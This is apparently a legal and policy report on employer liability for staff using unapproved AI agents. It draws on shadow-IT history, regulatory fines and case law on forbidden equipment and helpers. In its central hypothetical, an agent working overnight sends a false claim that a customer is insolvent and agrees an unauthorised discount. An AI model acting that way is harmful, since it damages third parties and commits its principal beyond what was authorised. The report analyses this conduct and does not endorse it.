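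News reports also tend to put approved and unapproved agents in the same story. The Decoder's article on Meta's forum post cites Yue's inbox and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business as examples of one trend. The outage followed code changes by agents that Amazon itself had deployed. Down's article also covers Amazon, whose employees complained that management was pushing AI into all of their work. An employer that orders staff to use agents is in a very different position from one that has banned them, and only the second has a shadow agent problem.

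Firms also choose which incidents to report, within legal limits. Vercel had little choice, because its customers needed to change their passwords and a hacker was already advertising the data. A distributor that honours an unauthorised $20,000 discount has no reason to tell anyone. It might not work out that an agent was responsible, and if it did, it might prefer to deal privately with the employee who launched it.

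This probably explains why the incidents above involve exposed data, copied credentials and deletions, but never an agent that told customers something false about another business or agreed to a bad price. Those two acts account for $220,000 of the $300,000 that Dana's agent cost. Such losses may be rare, or firms may settle them privately, and incident reports don't show which.

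## How firms handled earlier unapproved technology

The incidents involving agents are too recent to show who finally answers for the harm. But since the 1980s staff have adopted other technology before their employers did, and in some of those cases regulators have decided what the employer should have done.

### Spreadsheets and other staff-built programs

Until around 1980, an employee who wanted a new calculation from the company's computer usually had to ask the data-processing department to program it. Personal computers and spreadsheet programs such as VisiCalc, which went on sale in 1979, let accountants and analysts do the work themselves. Academics called this end-user computing. John Rockart and Lauren Flannery interviewed 200 users at seven companies for *The Management of End User Computing* (1983) and found that end-user computing was growing much faster than the data-processing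 departments' own work.

When employees built their own spreadsheets, the usual harm was a wrong number. Raymond Panko's *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998) reviewed audits and experiments that found mistakes in a large share of the spreadsheets examined, and found that the people who built them were too confident in their work. Few firms could have banned spreadsheets. Many instead listed the important ones and checked them, especially after the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting.

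The best-known loss is JPMorgan Chase's in 2012, caused by a trader the press called the "London Whale." According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank lost $6 billion on credit derivatives and partly blamed a spreadsheet in its own report. The spreadsheet calculated value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days, such as one in twenty.

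The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the correct result was 2 divided by 5, or 0.4, but the formula gave 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. JPMorgan's investigators thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes their finding that the manual process was "error prone", with staff copying and pasting data without enough quality control. According to a passage of the bank's report reproduced by Calleam, a consultancy, the person who developed the model had never built one of this kind before.

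A spreadsheet at JPMorgan made a trading position look safer than it was while people were deciding what to do about it, but it did not place any trades. It wasn't strictly shadow IT, because a risk committee had approved the model, though the bank never automated the calculations behind it. JPMorgan bore the trading loss, and in 2013 American and British regulators fined it about $920 million over its controls and its reporting of the loss.

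### Cloud services and personal devices

Cloud services made unapproved technology harder to see, because an employee could move company files to a private account without installing anything. According to *Shadow IT*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in July 2023, staff commonly turn to unapproved technology because they run out of storage, cannot share data with an outside partner, have no approved messaging tool, or wait too long for an answer to a request. Silic and Back found in *Shadow IT: A View from Behind the Curtain* (2014) that employees used unapproved software heavily and that it helped them work faster and collaborate.

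DIGIT cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 41% of employees had acquired, modified or created technology outside the IT department's view. Much of this broad category may have been harmless, but the NCSC is concerned that the organisation can't tell whether it is. The organisation may not have a backup of the files or know who else can open them, and it learns of the problem only when something goes wrong.

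Firms first tried to block unapproved services. Many later added tools such as cloud access security brokers, which show a firm which outside services its staff use and can restrict them. The NCSC recommends tools of this kind, but puts as much weight on removing the reasons for shadow IT. It advises organisations to avoid unnecessary lockdowns, answer requests quickly and move data from unapproved services into supported ones. It also advises against blaming or punishing staff, because colleagues would then hide their own workarounds. New Zealand's NCSC similarly warns in *Managing unsanctioned IT* that a total ban may achieve less than better processes.

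The New Zealand Government's *Manage shadow cloud in your organisation* sets out a procedure for dealing with unapproved cloud services. An agency ranks the services it has found, assesses the risk to the information in them, and then decides whether to stop using each one, replace it or add it to the approved list. Microsoft's *Start reducing your organization's Shadow IT risk in 3 steps* recommends that a central team keep an inventory and that one person in each department answer for its security.

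This is sensible advice from people who deal with the problem, but it isn't evidence that the approach reduces losses. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Netskope, which recorded a fall in the use of personal AI apps as employers bought company accounts, though the decline later stalled. Approved alternatives seem to win back many people, but not all. Firms probably bore most of the cost of unapproved cloud services themselves, and they had little reason to publicise it.

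### Business on WhatsApp and personal phones

Firms paid the largest penalties over employees' use of messaging apps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, had subpoenaed JPMorgan's messages while investigating some of the bank's trading. According to the CFTC (2021), a third party's documents then revealed that JPMorgan traders had been doing business by WhatsApp and personal text. The bank should have produced some of those messages but had not kept them. When CFTC staff raised the matter, JPMorgan told them it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding.

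JPMorgan employees had been using unapproved channels for business messages since at least July 2015. The bank's own policy prohibited this, and some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy broke it themselves. The bank admitted the facts and agreed to pay $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and, on the same day, another $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC announced its settlement in *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021).

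The legal basis was a duty to keep records and to supervise staff. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep communications that relate to their "business as such". If a broker texts a client from a private phone and the firm keeps no copy, the firm has broken the rule, even if it had told the broker not to text and the client lost nothing. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, has complained that this amounts to strict liability, with no credit for good-faith efforts to comply, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*.

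The SEC did sometimes give credit when it set the penalty. Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that reported itself, paid no penalty in 2024. Two commissioners still dissented from the finding against it. They noted that Qatalyst had been working on the problem for at least sixteen years, and doubted that firms had any "achievable path to compliance" (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*).

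JPMorgan's settlement was the first of many. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 financial year, which began in October 2021. The CFTC's total penalties had reached $1.124 billion when it fined US Bank $6 million and Oppenheimer $1 million, according to GRIP's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms*. In both cases, the CFTC checked the personal devices of a sample of employees and found that all of them had broken their firm's rules.

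Those two figures add up to about $3.4 billion. Compliance Week puts the combined total at nearly $3.6 billion, and later CFTC cases may explain the difference. The number of firms that paid is less clear. The CFTC earlier attributed $1.091 billion to 18 institutions, but some of them, including JPMorgan, had also paid the SEC, so adding the two agencies' counts would include them twice.

### What has happened since 2025

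The SEC's campaign ended in January 2025, just before the change of administration, with a last group of settlements of $600,000 to $12 million. Choe and Patrone, writing in March 2026, found no similar SEC case since. In April 2026 the SEC, under its current leadership, said it had identified no direct harm to investors in the 95 cases and called them a misuse of its resources.

The SEC has nevertheless refused to undo the old settlements, citing the need for finality, and the rule is still in force. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss a record-keeping charge against Arete Wealth Management, a broker-dealer. Arete argued that "business as such" was too vague and that the whole industry had the same problem. The judge rejected both arguments, writing that "the rules say what they say". The ruling came early in the case, and the SEC must still prove the charge.

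The SEC also charged individual Arete brokers with aiding and abetting the firm's breach. The judge let that charge proceed, partly because the brokers allegedly knew that Arete banned texting and texted anyway to avoid review. An employee who breaks the policy can therefore face a penalty too, though this doesn't release the firm from liability.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has changed less than the SEC. In January 2026, it fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 for an off-channel violation. Sullivan (2026) argues in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* that firms should not expect FINRA to relax just because the SEC has.

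The rule may also change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither appears to have come out by early December. SIFMA is lobbying for a narrower rule and argues in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) that firms now keep far too many messages at great expense. Its data come from small, informal surveys of the industry it represents.

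### The NHS Lanarkshire group chat

Such record-keeping rules apply only to certain industries, but data protection law covers almost any organisation that handles personal data. In July 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applied it to a group chat at NHS Lanarkshire, a Scottish health board.

The ICO's *Reprimand* describes a clinical team that set up a WhatsApp group in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic emptied offices, to replace in-person conversations. Over the next two years, the 26 staff with access made at least 533 entries with patients' names, at least 215 of which included phone numbers. They also shared 15 images and three videos, some with clinical information. Somebody once added the wrong person to the group, and that person could see the names and addresses of two children.

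The board had not approved WhatsApp for patient data, and the team used it without the organisation's knowledge. But that same month the board had put the app on its own download portal so that senior managers could coordinate their response to the pandemic. It expected staff to share only basic information on the app. Some staff asked their managers whether they could use WhatsApp and got no clear answer. Others assumed it was fine because a particular colleague, whose role the ICO has redacted, was in the group. The distinction drawn earlier for agents, between making a tool available and approving a particular use of it, applies here too.

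The ICO found that the board had broken its duties to keep personal data secure. The board had done no risk assessment before offering the app, its policies did not clearly mention messaging apps, and it had sent staff no extra guidance on data protection when they began working remotely. The ICO accepted that staff were entitled to see their own patients' data and that the work phones had security controls, but it still found the board in breach.

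The consequences were mild. The board received a reprimand but no fine, as Computer Weekly's *Scottish NHS trust ducks fine after staff shared patient data via WhatsApp* confirms. The board seized the phones of the staff involved and issued new ones. Its investigators recommended retraining and new procedures. The board did not tell most of the patients about the chat because it thought that doing so would cause needless distress. The reprimand does not mention payment to anyone.

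| Episode | Harm | Response | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's risk spreadsheets, 2012 | The bank underestimated its risk and lost $6 billion | An internal investigation | JPMorgan, through the loss and about $920 million in fines |
| Cloud services and personal devices | Loss of control over company data | Blocking, then discovery tools and approved alternatives | Usually the firm, in private |
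| Financial firms' off-channel messages, from 2021 | Missing records; the SEC now says no direct harm to investors | Penalties, device checks and outside consultants | The firms, and in the Arete case possibly individual brokers |
| NHS Lanarkshire, 2020 to 2022 | Patient data on an unapproved app, with one disclosure to an outsider | New phones, and recommended retraining and procedures | The health board, with a reprimand |

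### Why a written ban did not protect the firm

JPMorgan paid $200 million even though its employees had broken a clear bank rule, because the bank had broken the law by failing to keep their messages and supervise them. The ICO criticised NHS Lanarkshire for not having a clear rule, but a clear rule might not have been enough, since the ICO also wanted a risk assessment before staff could download the app.

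Dana's distributor falls between the earlier cases. It has a written ban, which Lanarkshire lacked, but it left its settings open. The earlier cases suggest that a regulator investigating the leaked file, which contained the personal data of 2,000 people, would look at those settings and give the ban only limited weight.

These cases help much less with the rest of Dana's $300,000. No record-keeping rule required the distributor to stop its staff calling a customer insolvent or offering a 30% discount. Anyone who lost money as a result would have to bring a private claim, and the penalties against financial firms don't show how such claims would be decided. Fines also go to the state, so even the 2,000 people in the leaked file could receive nothing after a regulator punished the distributor.

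### Where the comparison with agents fails

Employees in the surveys of AI use gave some of the same reasons for adopting the technology that the NCSC lists for shadow IT, such as slow approvals. In September 2026 the agency extended its advice to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency again recommends reducing unapproved use, because organisations cannot block every tool.

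But with the older tools, a person took the step that caused the harm. At JPMorgan, traders and managers acted on a number that a spreadsheet produced. On WhatsApp, people wrote the messages. An employee could already have written a spreadsheet macro that emailed forty customers overnight, but that employee would have chosen the wording in advance and could have read it. Dana chose only the goal, and the agent wrote the sentence about insolvency while Dana was asleep. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* makes the same comparison in general terms, describing shadow AI as similar to shadow IT but with risks that autonomy amplifies.

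How long the use lasts matters even more. JPMorgan's messaging went on for about six years and Lanarkshire's chat for two, so both organisations had many chances to notice. Dana's agent did all its damage in one night, before any list of connected apps would have shown it. Discovery tools are more useful against an agent that runs for months.

An attacker can also gain more from an agent than from a chat group. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports the NCSC's warning that an attacker who exploits a weakness in an agent can gain the same data, services and privileges as the agent. An outsider in the Lanarkshire chat could read what staff had posted there, while someone who took over Dana's agent could search the whole customer database and send email from Dana's account.

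Agents therefore weaken the case for relying on detecting unapproved tools after staff start using them, and strengthen the case for limits that apply before the first task, such as blocking staff by default from connecting outside apps to company mail. This default conflicts with the NCSC's advice against unnecessary lockdowns unless the firm approves reasonable requests within a day or so. If approval takes a month, experience with earlier unapproved technology suggests that some employees will get around the block, for example by forwarding work to a private account where the firm's settings don't apply.

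## Court decisions on employees who break their employer's rules

The customer whom Dana's agent called insolvent cannot rely on the duties that regulators enforced against JPMorgan and NHS Lanarkshire. To hold the distributor vicariously liable, the customer must show that Dana committed a wrong within the scope of her employment. If it can, the distributor must pay even though it had forbidden what she was doing. Courts have accepted since the 1860s that a ban does not always protect the employer, but they have had more trouble saying which bans do.

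### The tests for scope of employment

Many American courts start from the Restatements of Agency, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics. Courts are free to depart from them. Section 228 of the Second Restatement, published in 1958, sets three main conditions for an act to fall within the scope of employment. The act must be the kind of thing the employer hired the person to do, it must happen substantially within the authorised time and place, and the employee must intend it at least partly to serve the employer. A fourth condition concerns the deliberate use of force.

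Under Section 230, an act may also be within the scope of employment even though the employer has forbidden it. Section 229 lists ten considerations for judging unauthorised acts, including whether such employees commonly do the same thing, whether the employer had reason to expect it, and whether the employer supplied the tool that caused the harm. Dana's customer could cite the surveys of unapproved AI use on the first two. The distributor could reply on the third that it supplied the mailbox but not the agent.

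The online casebook chapter *Vicarious Liability* reprints these sections as part of a 1979 Wyoming decision. A carpenter had left a building site, with permission and without pay, to deposit his pay cheque, and had a collision on the way back. The injured couple argued that the errand served his employer because it kept him happy and so made him work better. The court rejected this, pointing out that by the same reasoning employees on holiday would count as being at work.

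The Third Restatement (2006) relies much more on the employee's purpose. Under section 7.07, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work, and outside it when they pursue a separate course of action that is not meant to benefit the employer in any way. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, finds that most American courts apply some version of this test of motive. He also notes that time and place are less useful guides now that people work from home at all hours. It therefore probably matters little that Dana's agent worked overnight.

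Geistfeld quotes the scholar Daniel Harris's argument for ignoring an employer's orders when deciding whether the employer is liable. If companies were liable only for acts they had authorised, they could order all their staff to be careful and then call every careless act unauthorised. Companies would then be liable only for what they had officially meant to do, although individuals would still be liable for what they actually did. The argument applies well to a firm that publishes a policy against unapproved AI and never enforces it.

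A minority of American courts, led by California's, ask whether the business foreseeably created the risk. One California court held an employer liable after a worker threw a hammer during an argument on a building site, although throwing it did nothing for the employer. Under this approach, Dana's customer could easily show that the act was within the scope of employment, since it would surprise few people that a sales representative with a pile of unpaid invoices tried software that offers to chase them.

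English courts long used a formula from the textbook *Salmond on Torts*. An employer answered for acts it had authorised and for wrongful ways of doing them, but not for an employee's independent acts. Since 2001 the courts have asked whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that it is fair to regard it as part of the job.

The Morrisons data leak shows one limit of the "close connection" test. According to the UK Supreme Court's page on *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee with a grudge against the supermarket chain copied payroll data he had for his work onto a USB stick in November 2013. He uploaded the data to a file-sharing website in January 2014 and later sent it to newspapers. A criminal court sentenced him to eight years in prison. The data concerned about 100,000 employees, more than 9,000 of whom claimed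 compensation, according to CPB Law's *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020).

The lower courts held Morrisons liable, finding an unbroken chain of events between the employee's work and the leak. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that it was not enough that his job had given him the opportunity. According to XpertHR's case report *Supreme Court*, the court found that he was pursuing "a personal vendetta" rather than furthering his employer's business.

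The distributor that employs Dana cannot use Morrisons' defence, because Dana wanted the invoices paid. It could if she had been about to resign and had used the agent to harm the firm's customers out of spite. The victims would then have to claim against Dana or prove that the distributor itself had been careless. The Supreme Court also said that the Data Protection Act 1998 did not rule out vicarious liability, so an employer may still be liable at common law for a data leak caused by a careless employee who was trying to do their job.

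### Bans on the job and bans on the method

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the path of a rival bus. His employer had given its drivers a card saying that they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus". The trial judge told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for its purposes, but not if he had acted for his own. The jury found the company liable, and the judges upheld the verdict.

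Mr Justice Blackburn gave the example of a footman who drives the coach because he thinks it is in his master's interest. Driving is not a footman's job, so his good intentions may not be enough to make the master liable. In 1914 Lord Dunedin distinguished prohibitions that limit the sphere of employment from those that deal only with conduct within it. An employee who breaks the first kind has stepped outside the job, while one who breaks the second is doing the job badly and the employer remains liable.

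Most bans can be described as limiting either how employees do their job or what the job is. The injured person's lawyer will say that the employee was hired to deliver goods and delivered them in a forbidden manner, while the employer's lawyer will say that the employee was never hired to do the forbidden thing. In *Ilkiw v Samuels* (1963), Lord Justice Diplock proposed a way to choose between these descriptions. The court should first work out what the job would have been without the ban. It should look at the job broadly, without splitting it into parts such as driving and loading, and answer as a jury would.

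That approach helped an injured child in *Rose v. Plenty and Co-operative Retail Services Ltd* (1976, Lloyd's Law Reports). A dairy had told its milkmen not to employ children on their rounds, but one of them did, and the boy was injured. The appeal judges held the dairy liable by two to one. The milkman's job was to take his float round, deliver milk, and collect empties and money, and the boy was on the float to help with that work. Lord Justice Scarman called using the boy a prohibited "mode" of doing the job.

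Thirty years earlier, in *Twine v Bean's Express Ltd* (1946), a delivery van driver gave a man a lift against his employer's orders, and the passenger died. The employer was not liable because the ban limited the scope of the driver's job. The majority in the milkman's case declined to follow that reasoning. The two results can still be reconciled, because the boy was helping to deliver milk, whereas the passenger did not help with the van driver's deliveries.

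The cases on people who moved vehicles without permission are harder to reconcile. In *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), a garage was liable for a hand who drove although he had no licence and his employer had expressly forbidden it. His job included pushing cars out of the way, so driving one could be seen as a forbidden way of doing that job. In *Kay v I.T.W. Ltd*, a warehouse worker wanted to bring in a fork-lift truck, but a customer's five-ton lorry was in the way. He tried to move it and injured the chief storekeeper, who was helping to load it, and the firm had to pay damages. The worker's ordinary duties included driving the fork-lift and a light van, according to Commercial Motor's *Firm must pay 2250 damages because employee moved*.

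But in *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), the Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. A bus was blocking another bus in a garage, and the driver asked his conductor to fetch an engineer to move it. The conductor, who had never driven a bus, started it instead. He could not stop it, and it trapped the driver between the two vehicles. London Transport had repeatedly told conductors, in its rule book and on notice boards, that they must never drive. Lord Justice Megaw concluded that driving was not part of a conductor's job, regardless of the ban.

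Megaw reached this result with some regret. He thought it odd that an employer could be liable for an employee who was defrauding it, but not for one who broke a rule while trying to help. He also said that London Transport would have been in great difficulty if it had not made the limit on the conductor's duties clear to him. So even where a ban can protect an employer, the employee must know about it, and putting it in a handbook that nobody reads may not be enough.

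### Unauthorised equipment

A group of American cases concerns employees who did their ordinary work with equipment their employer had not approved. Under the unauthorised-instrumentality rule in section 239 of the Second Restatement, an employer is not liable for an employee's negligence in using equipment of a substantially different kind from what it authorised, or equipment that both sides understand the employer has no right to control. This rule is the most promising argument for a firm whose employee has used an AI agent without approval.

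The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Rankin v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1946) shows how the rule works. A sixteen-year-old Western Union messenger in Lincoln had two bicycles, an ordinary one and a light racing model. The company allowed him to deliver messages by bicycle but had told him not to use the racer. In March 1945 he set off on the ordinary bicycle, rode round the block, swapped it for the racer and made his deliveries. On the way back he turned a corner at 20 to 25 miles an hour and hit a woman crossing the street.

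Western Union argued that it could not be liable when the boy had broken a direct order without its knowledge. The court asked only whether a racing bicycle was substantially different from an ordinary one. The racing bicycle was easier to handle and had better brakes. The court decided that the two were of the same sort, and Western Union had to pay.

The court distinguished a series of cases in which the employee had changed to a different kind of transport altogether, and the employer had escaped:

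| What the employer had authorised | What the employee used | State |
|---|---|---|
| A bicycle | A car | Ohio, Arkansas, Iowa and Alabama |
| Walking or a push cart | A wagon | New Jersey |
| Company trucks | The driver's own car | New Jersey |
| Walking or a wheelbarrow | A car | Louisiana |
| The trolley | The employee's own car | New Jersey |

In the Arkansas case, Western Union had let messengers use cars until business declined, then ordered them back to bicycles. A messenger took his car one rainy evening because he wanted to finish an errand quickly and get back to studying for school. The court reasoned that an employer has the right to choose the tools for its work, and that the messenger had picked a much more dangerous one. It would have ruled differently if the errand had required a car, or if the company had known and approved.

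In *Blackman v. Atlantic City & Shore Railroad* (1941), New Jersey's highest court considered a bus driver who hit someone while driving his own car from Ocean City to Atlantic City after his shift. He was going to the company's office to hand in the day's fares, as his duties allowed. The company had given him free travel on its trolleys, and there was no evidence that it knew he owned a car. The court held that the trip was within his duties but driving his own car was not, because the car was for his own convenience, unknown to the company and beyond its control, "actual or potential".

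The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. Leonard Lockhart* (1942). A railway's carpenter and handyman had to travel between two Toronto stations to try a key in a lock. The railway kept rail vehicles for such trips and sometimes handed out tram tickets, but he drove his own uninsured car and injured a child. The railway had put up notices forbidding staff to use uninsured cars on its business, and the foreman had already reprimanded him for doing so.

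The judges accepted that the railway had not tolerated uninsured driving, but still held it liable. The carpenter had to travel to do his job, and the railway would have let him drive if he had been insured, so the ban restricted only how he did his work. The judges added that the railway might well have had a defence if it had forbidden him to drive on its business at all, because it had hired him for carpentry.

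Later American judges have had doubts about the equipment rule. In *Wright v. Globe Porcelain Co* (1962), heard by the Superior Court of New Jersey, a labourer was loading a truck that had to be turned round before he could load the other side. The driver was at lunch, and the labourer backed the truck into the street himself, hitting a passing car and causing $710 of damage. He had no licence, and a few weeks earlier his supervisor had forbidden him to drive any company vehicle. The judges thought the rule would be "artificial and mischievous" if taken literally. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the labourer had implied authority, meaning permission that nobody has stated but the circumstances suggest.

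The New Jersey judges also quoted a leading textbook by Harper and James, according to which employers are liable for the use of forbidden equipment, at least where they might reasonably expect staff to use it. They cited a 1937 Maryland case in which a shop had warned a manager not to use his car on company business, but knew he had done so and took no adequate steps to prevent it. When he had to send out a delivery and had no other transport, the shop was liable for the accident that followed.

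The Third Restatement has no separate equipment rule. DeMott, who led its drafting, summarizes when it makes an employer vicariously liable in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014). Her summary has one ground for employees acting within the scope of employment and another for people acting with apparent authority, with no exception for unapproved equipment. Under section 7.07, the New Jersey bus driver might well have been within the scope of his employment, since he was delivering fares as his employer had told him to. But courts that adopted section 239 are still free to apply it, and a lawyer for a firm in Nebraska or New Jersey would raise it.

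Dana's distributor would compare the agent to the messenger's car. The distributor had approved email, which requires somebody to write and send each message. The agent wrote its own messages and sent them while Dana slept, so nobody could catch the false statement about the other customer. Under the official comment to section 239, the added risk from unauthorised equipment is an important fact, and that risk is large here. The agent also ran on the vendor's computers, outside the distributor's control.

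The customer would answer that the agent sent the false statement from the distributor's mailbox and used the distributor's customer list, and that Dana had permission to use both. On this view the agent is comparable to the racing bicycle, because it is a faster way to use approved tools. The point about control also favours the customer. The New Jersey railroad had no power over its driver's private car, whereas the distributor could have blocked outside apps in its settings or revoked the agent's permission.

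The distributor has the stronger argument about the kind of tool, because the difference between a letter someone reads and one nobody reads is greater than the difference between two bicycles. The customer has the stronger argument about control. A court that followed section 239 closely could find for the distributor, but many courts today would probably treat the choice of tool as one fact among several.

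### Unauthorised helpers

An AI agent can also be compared to a person who takes over an employee's work. In a line of English cases, mostly about drivers, courts have held employers liable for the employee's own carelessness in handing over the task. The injured person need not show that the helper was an employee or that the employer had agreed to the handover.

In *Engelhart v Farrant* (1897), a firm sent out a cart with a man to drive it and a boy to deliver parcels, and told the man not to leave the cart. He left it, the boy drove on, and the cart hit the plaintiff's carriage. The court held that the firm was liable if the man's negligence was an effective cause of the damage. In *Ricketts v Tilling* (1915), a bus driver sat beside his conductor and let him drive the bus through some side streets to turn it round. The conductor drove onto the pavement and seriously injured someone. Lord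 Justice Buckley said the driver had a duty either to prevent another person from driving or to make sure they drove properly.

In *Ilkiw v Samuels*, an employer had told its lorry driver to let nobody else drive. The driver let another man move the lorry without finding out whether he could drive, and the man, who was incompetent, injured the plaintiff. The employer was liable because its driver was still in charge of the lorry and had been careless with it, and because the ban concerned the way he did his job.

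The employer is not liable if the employee took proper care. In a case before the High Court of Lagos State, a driver's apprentice moved a lorry out of a queue while the driver was away, and there was an accident. The driver had taken the ignition key with him, so he had not been negligent, and the claim against his employer failed. A court in Calcutta had reached a similar result in the 1920s. A chauffeur found the lane to a repair shop impassable and went ahead on foot, leaving the car with a cleaner who was forbidden to drive but drove it anyway and hit a lamp post.

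Other courts have treated the handover itself as outside the employee's job. In the Supreme Court of India's *Sitaram Motilal Kalal v. Santanuprasad Jaishankar Bhatt* (1966), a man who ran a taxi for its owner let the taxi's cleaner take it for a driving test. The cleaner crashed, and a bystander lost a leg. Two of the three judges found for the owner, who had played no part in training the cleaner to drive. Justice Subba Rao, relying partly on the English cases, would have made the owner pay.

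American decisions are also divided. In 1932 a New York appeals court considered the case of a chauffeur who was told to put his employer's car in a garage but instead drove uptown to look for a room and have supper. He felt ill and asked a friend to drive, and the friend hit a pedestrian. Justice Martin thought it unreasonable that a chauffeur could make the owner liable by giving the wheel to any incompetent person he chose. But the decision depended largely on a state law that made car owners liable only for drivers who had their permission, and the chauffeur had already gone off on his own business. In Oklahoma in 1954, a jury was entitled to find an employer liable when its driver stopped at the roadside to sleep off some whisky and his helper, who had no authority to drive, tried to bring the truck home.

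Dana gave the agent a job and went to bed. By Buckley's standard, she neither kept the agent from sending messages nor made sure it sent them properly. Some agents can ask for approval before each email, and OpenAI's help page advises users not to give open-ended instructions, so the customer could show that Dana could have launched the agent more carefully. The customer could also use the distributor's ban as evidence that the distributor thought such tools were risky and that Dana knew it.

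The distributor's best reply would depend on what Dana had done to limit the agent. If she had tested it on ten invoices, restricted it to a fixed letter and set it to save anything else as a draft, and it had still sent the false statement because of a fault in the vendor's software, her case would be closer to that of the Lagos driver who took the key with him. A court might find that she had not been careless, in which case the distributor would not be liable for negligence on her part. Courts have barely begun to consider whether an employer could instead be liable for a wrong by the agent itself.

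Comparing the agent to a helper serves the customer better than comparing it to equipment, because the court would then ask how carefully Dana delegated the work rather than what kind of thing she delegated it to. The distributor would object that all these helpers were people, whom the victim could usually sue as well. Courts ordinarily treat software as a tool, but the tools in the older cases did not choose what to do next. A court could reasonably start from either comparison, and its choice might decide the claim.

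### The facts that would decide the claim about insolvency

Dana's purpose is the easiest point to establish. She was trying to collect money for the distributor. It would not matter if she also hoped for an early night or a bonus, since section 236 of the Second Restatement allows for mixed motives. Her purpose also distinguishes her from the employee in the English Morrisons case.

It is less clear whether chasing invoices was her job. At many firms, sales representatives chase their own customers for payment, and using an agent to do it is a forbidden way of doing their work, like the milkman's use of a young helper. At others, the accounts department chases payment, and a representative who takes it on resembles the conductor who moved the bus. The distributor's job descriptions could therefore matter more than its AI policy.

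The wording of the ban also matters. The distributor banned only *unapproved* AI tools, which implies that staff may use approved ones. The railway's notice similarly allowed insured cars but not uninsured ones, and the Privy Council treated that condition as a limit on how employees did their work. A firm that forbids all AI comes closer to the total ban on driving that the Privy Council thought might have protected the railway. The comparison is still imperfect, because the railway had not hired its carpenter to drive, while the distributor did hire Dana to write to customers.

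Courts would also look at how the firm enforced the ban. In a 1994 Utah case described in the *Vicarious Liability* chapter, a security guard drove across the road for a cup of soup and hit a motorcycle on her way back. Her employer knew that guards sometimes bought food there and had never disciplined anyone for it, and by her account the café's menu hung at her post. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the employer had tacitly approved of these trips. The distributor would face the same question if Dana's manager had known about the agent.

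In states that follow the Third Restatement, the customer may be able to avoid most of these questions. As DeMott explains, an employer can also be liable when someone commits a wrong while communicating with outsiders with apparent authority. The recipients got an email about their accounts from a sales representative, sent from the distributor's own address, and had good reason to think she spoke for the firm. If Dana is legally responsible for the false statement, which tool produced it may not matter. The road cases offer no guidance on this because apparent authority played no part in those accidents.

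The customer therefore has the stronger case on scope in both countries, if collecting payment was part of Dana's work. It would find it harder to prove that Dana herself committed a wrong.

### Questions the road cases leave open

The judges in the vehicle cases rarely had to ask whether anyone had done wrong, since the messenger took a corner too fast and the conductor could not drive. Dana, however, never saw the sentence about the other customer, so a court might have to decide whether she "published" it for the purposes of defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. Suing in negligence instead would be harder for the customer because its $200,000 loss is purely financial, and English and American courts award damages for such losses much less readily than for physical injury.

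The older cases also offer little guidance on how much an employer should know. A foreman could see which bicycle a messenger took, and the New Jersey court could treat the railroad's ignorance of its driver's car as entirely innocent. A firm that leaves its settings open and never checks the list of connected apps is ignorant partly by choice. Judges might count that against the firm when deciding what was within Dana's job, or consider it only in a claim that the firm itself was careless.

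Insurance may also matter. Justice Subba Rao thought that Indian courts could take a more generous view of liability for cars because the law obliged owners to insure against injuries to other people, so the cost fell on an insurer. The law does not require comparable insurance for AI agents, so a judge who extended the road cases to Dana's distributor could not assume that anyone but the distributor would pay.

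## Court decisions and legal opinion on software that acts by itself

Somebody had been careless in nearly all the vehicle cases, but an agent may write a false sentence overnight without anybody having been careless. The fullest legal opinion on this problem comes from England, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* in July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, and six barristers drafted the statement.

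The statement does not bind any court, and the law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the taskforce told readers not to rely on it in any particular circumstances. But Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that advised the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Few claims over harm done by AI have reached an English court, so the first judges to hear them will probably read the new statement.

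The taskforce considered only harm that nobody intended. It left out data protection and the formation of contracts by AI, so of the three things Dana's agent did, it directly addresses only the false statement that a customer was insolvent.

### No employee's wrong, no vicarious liability

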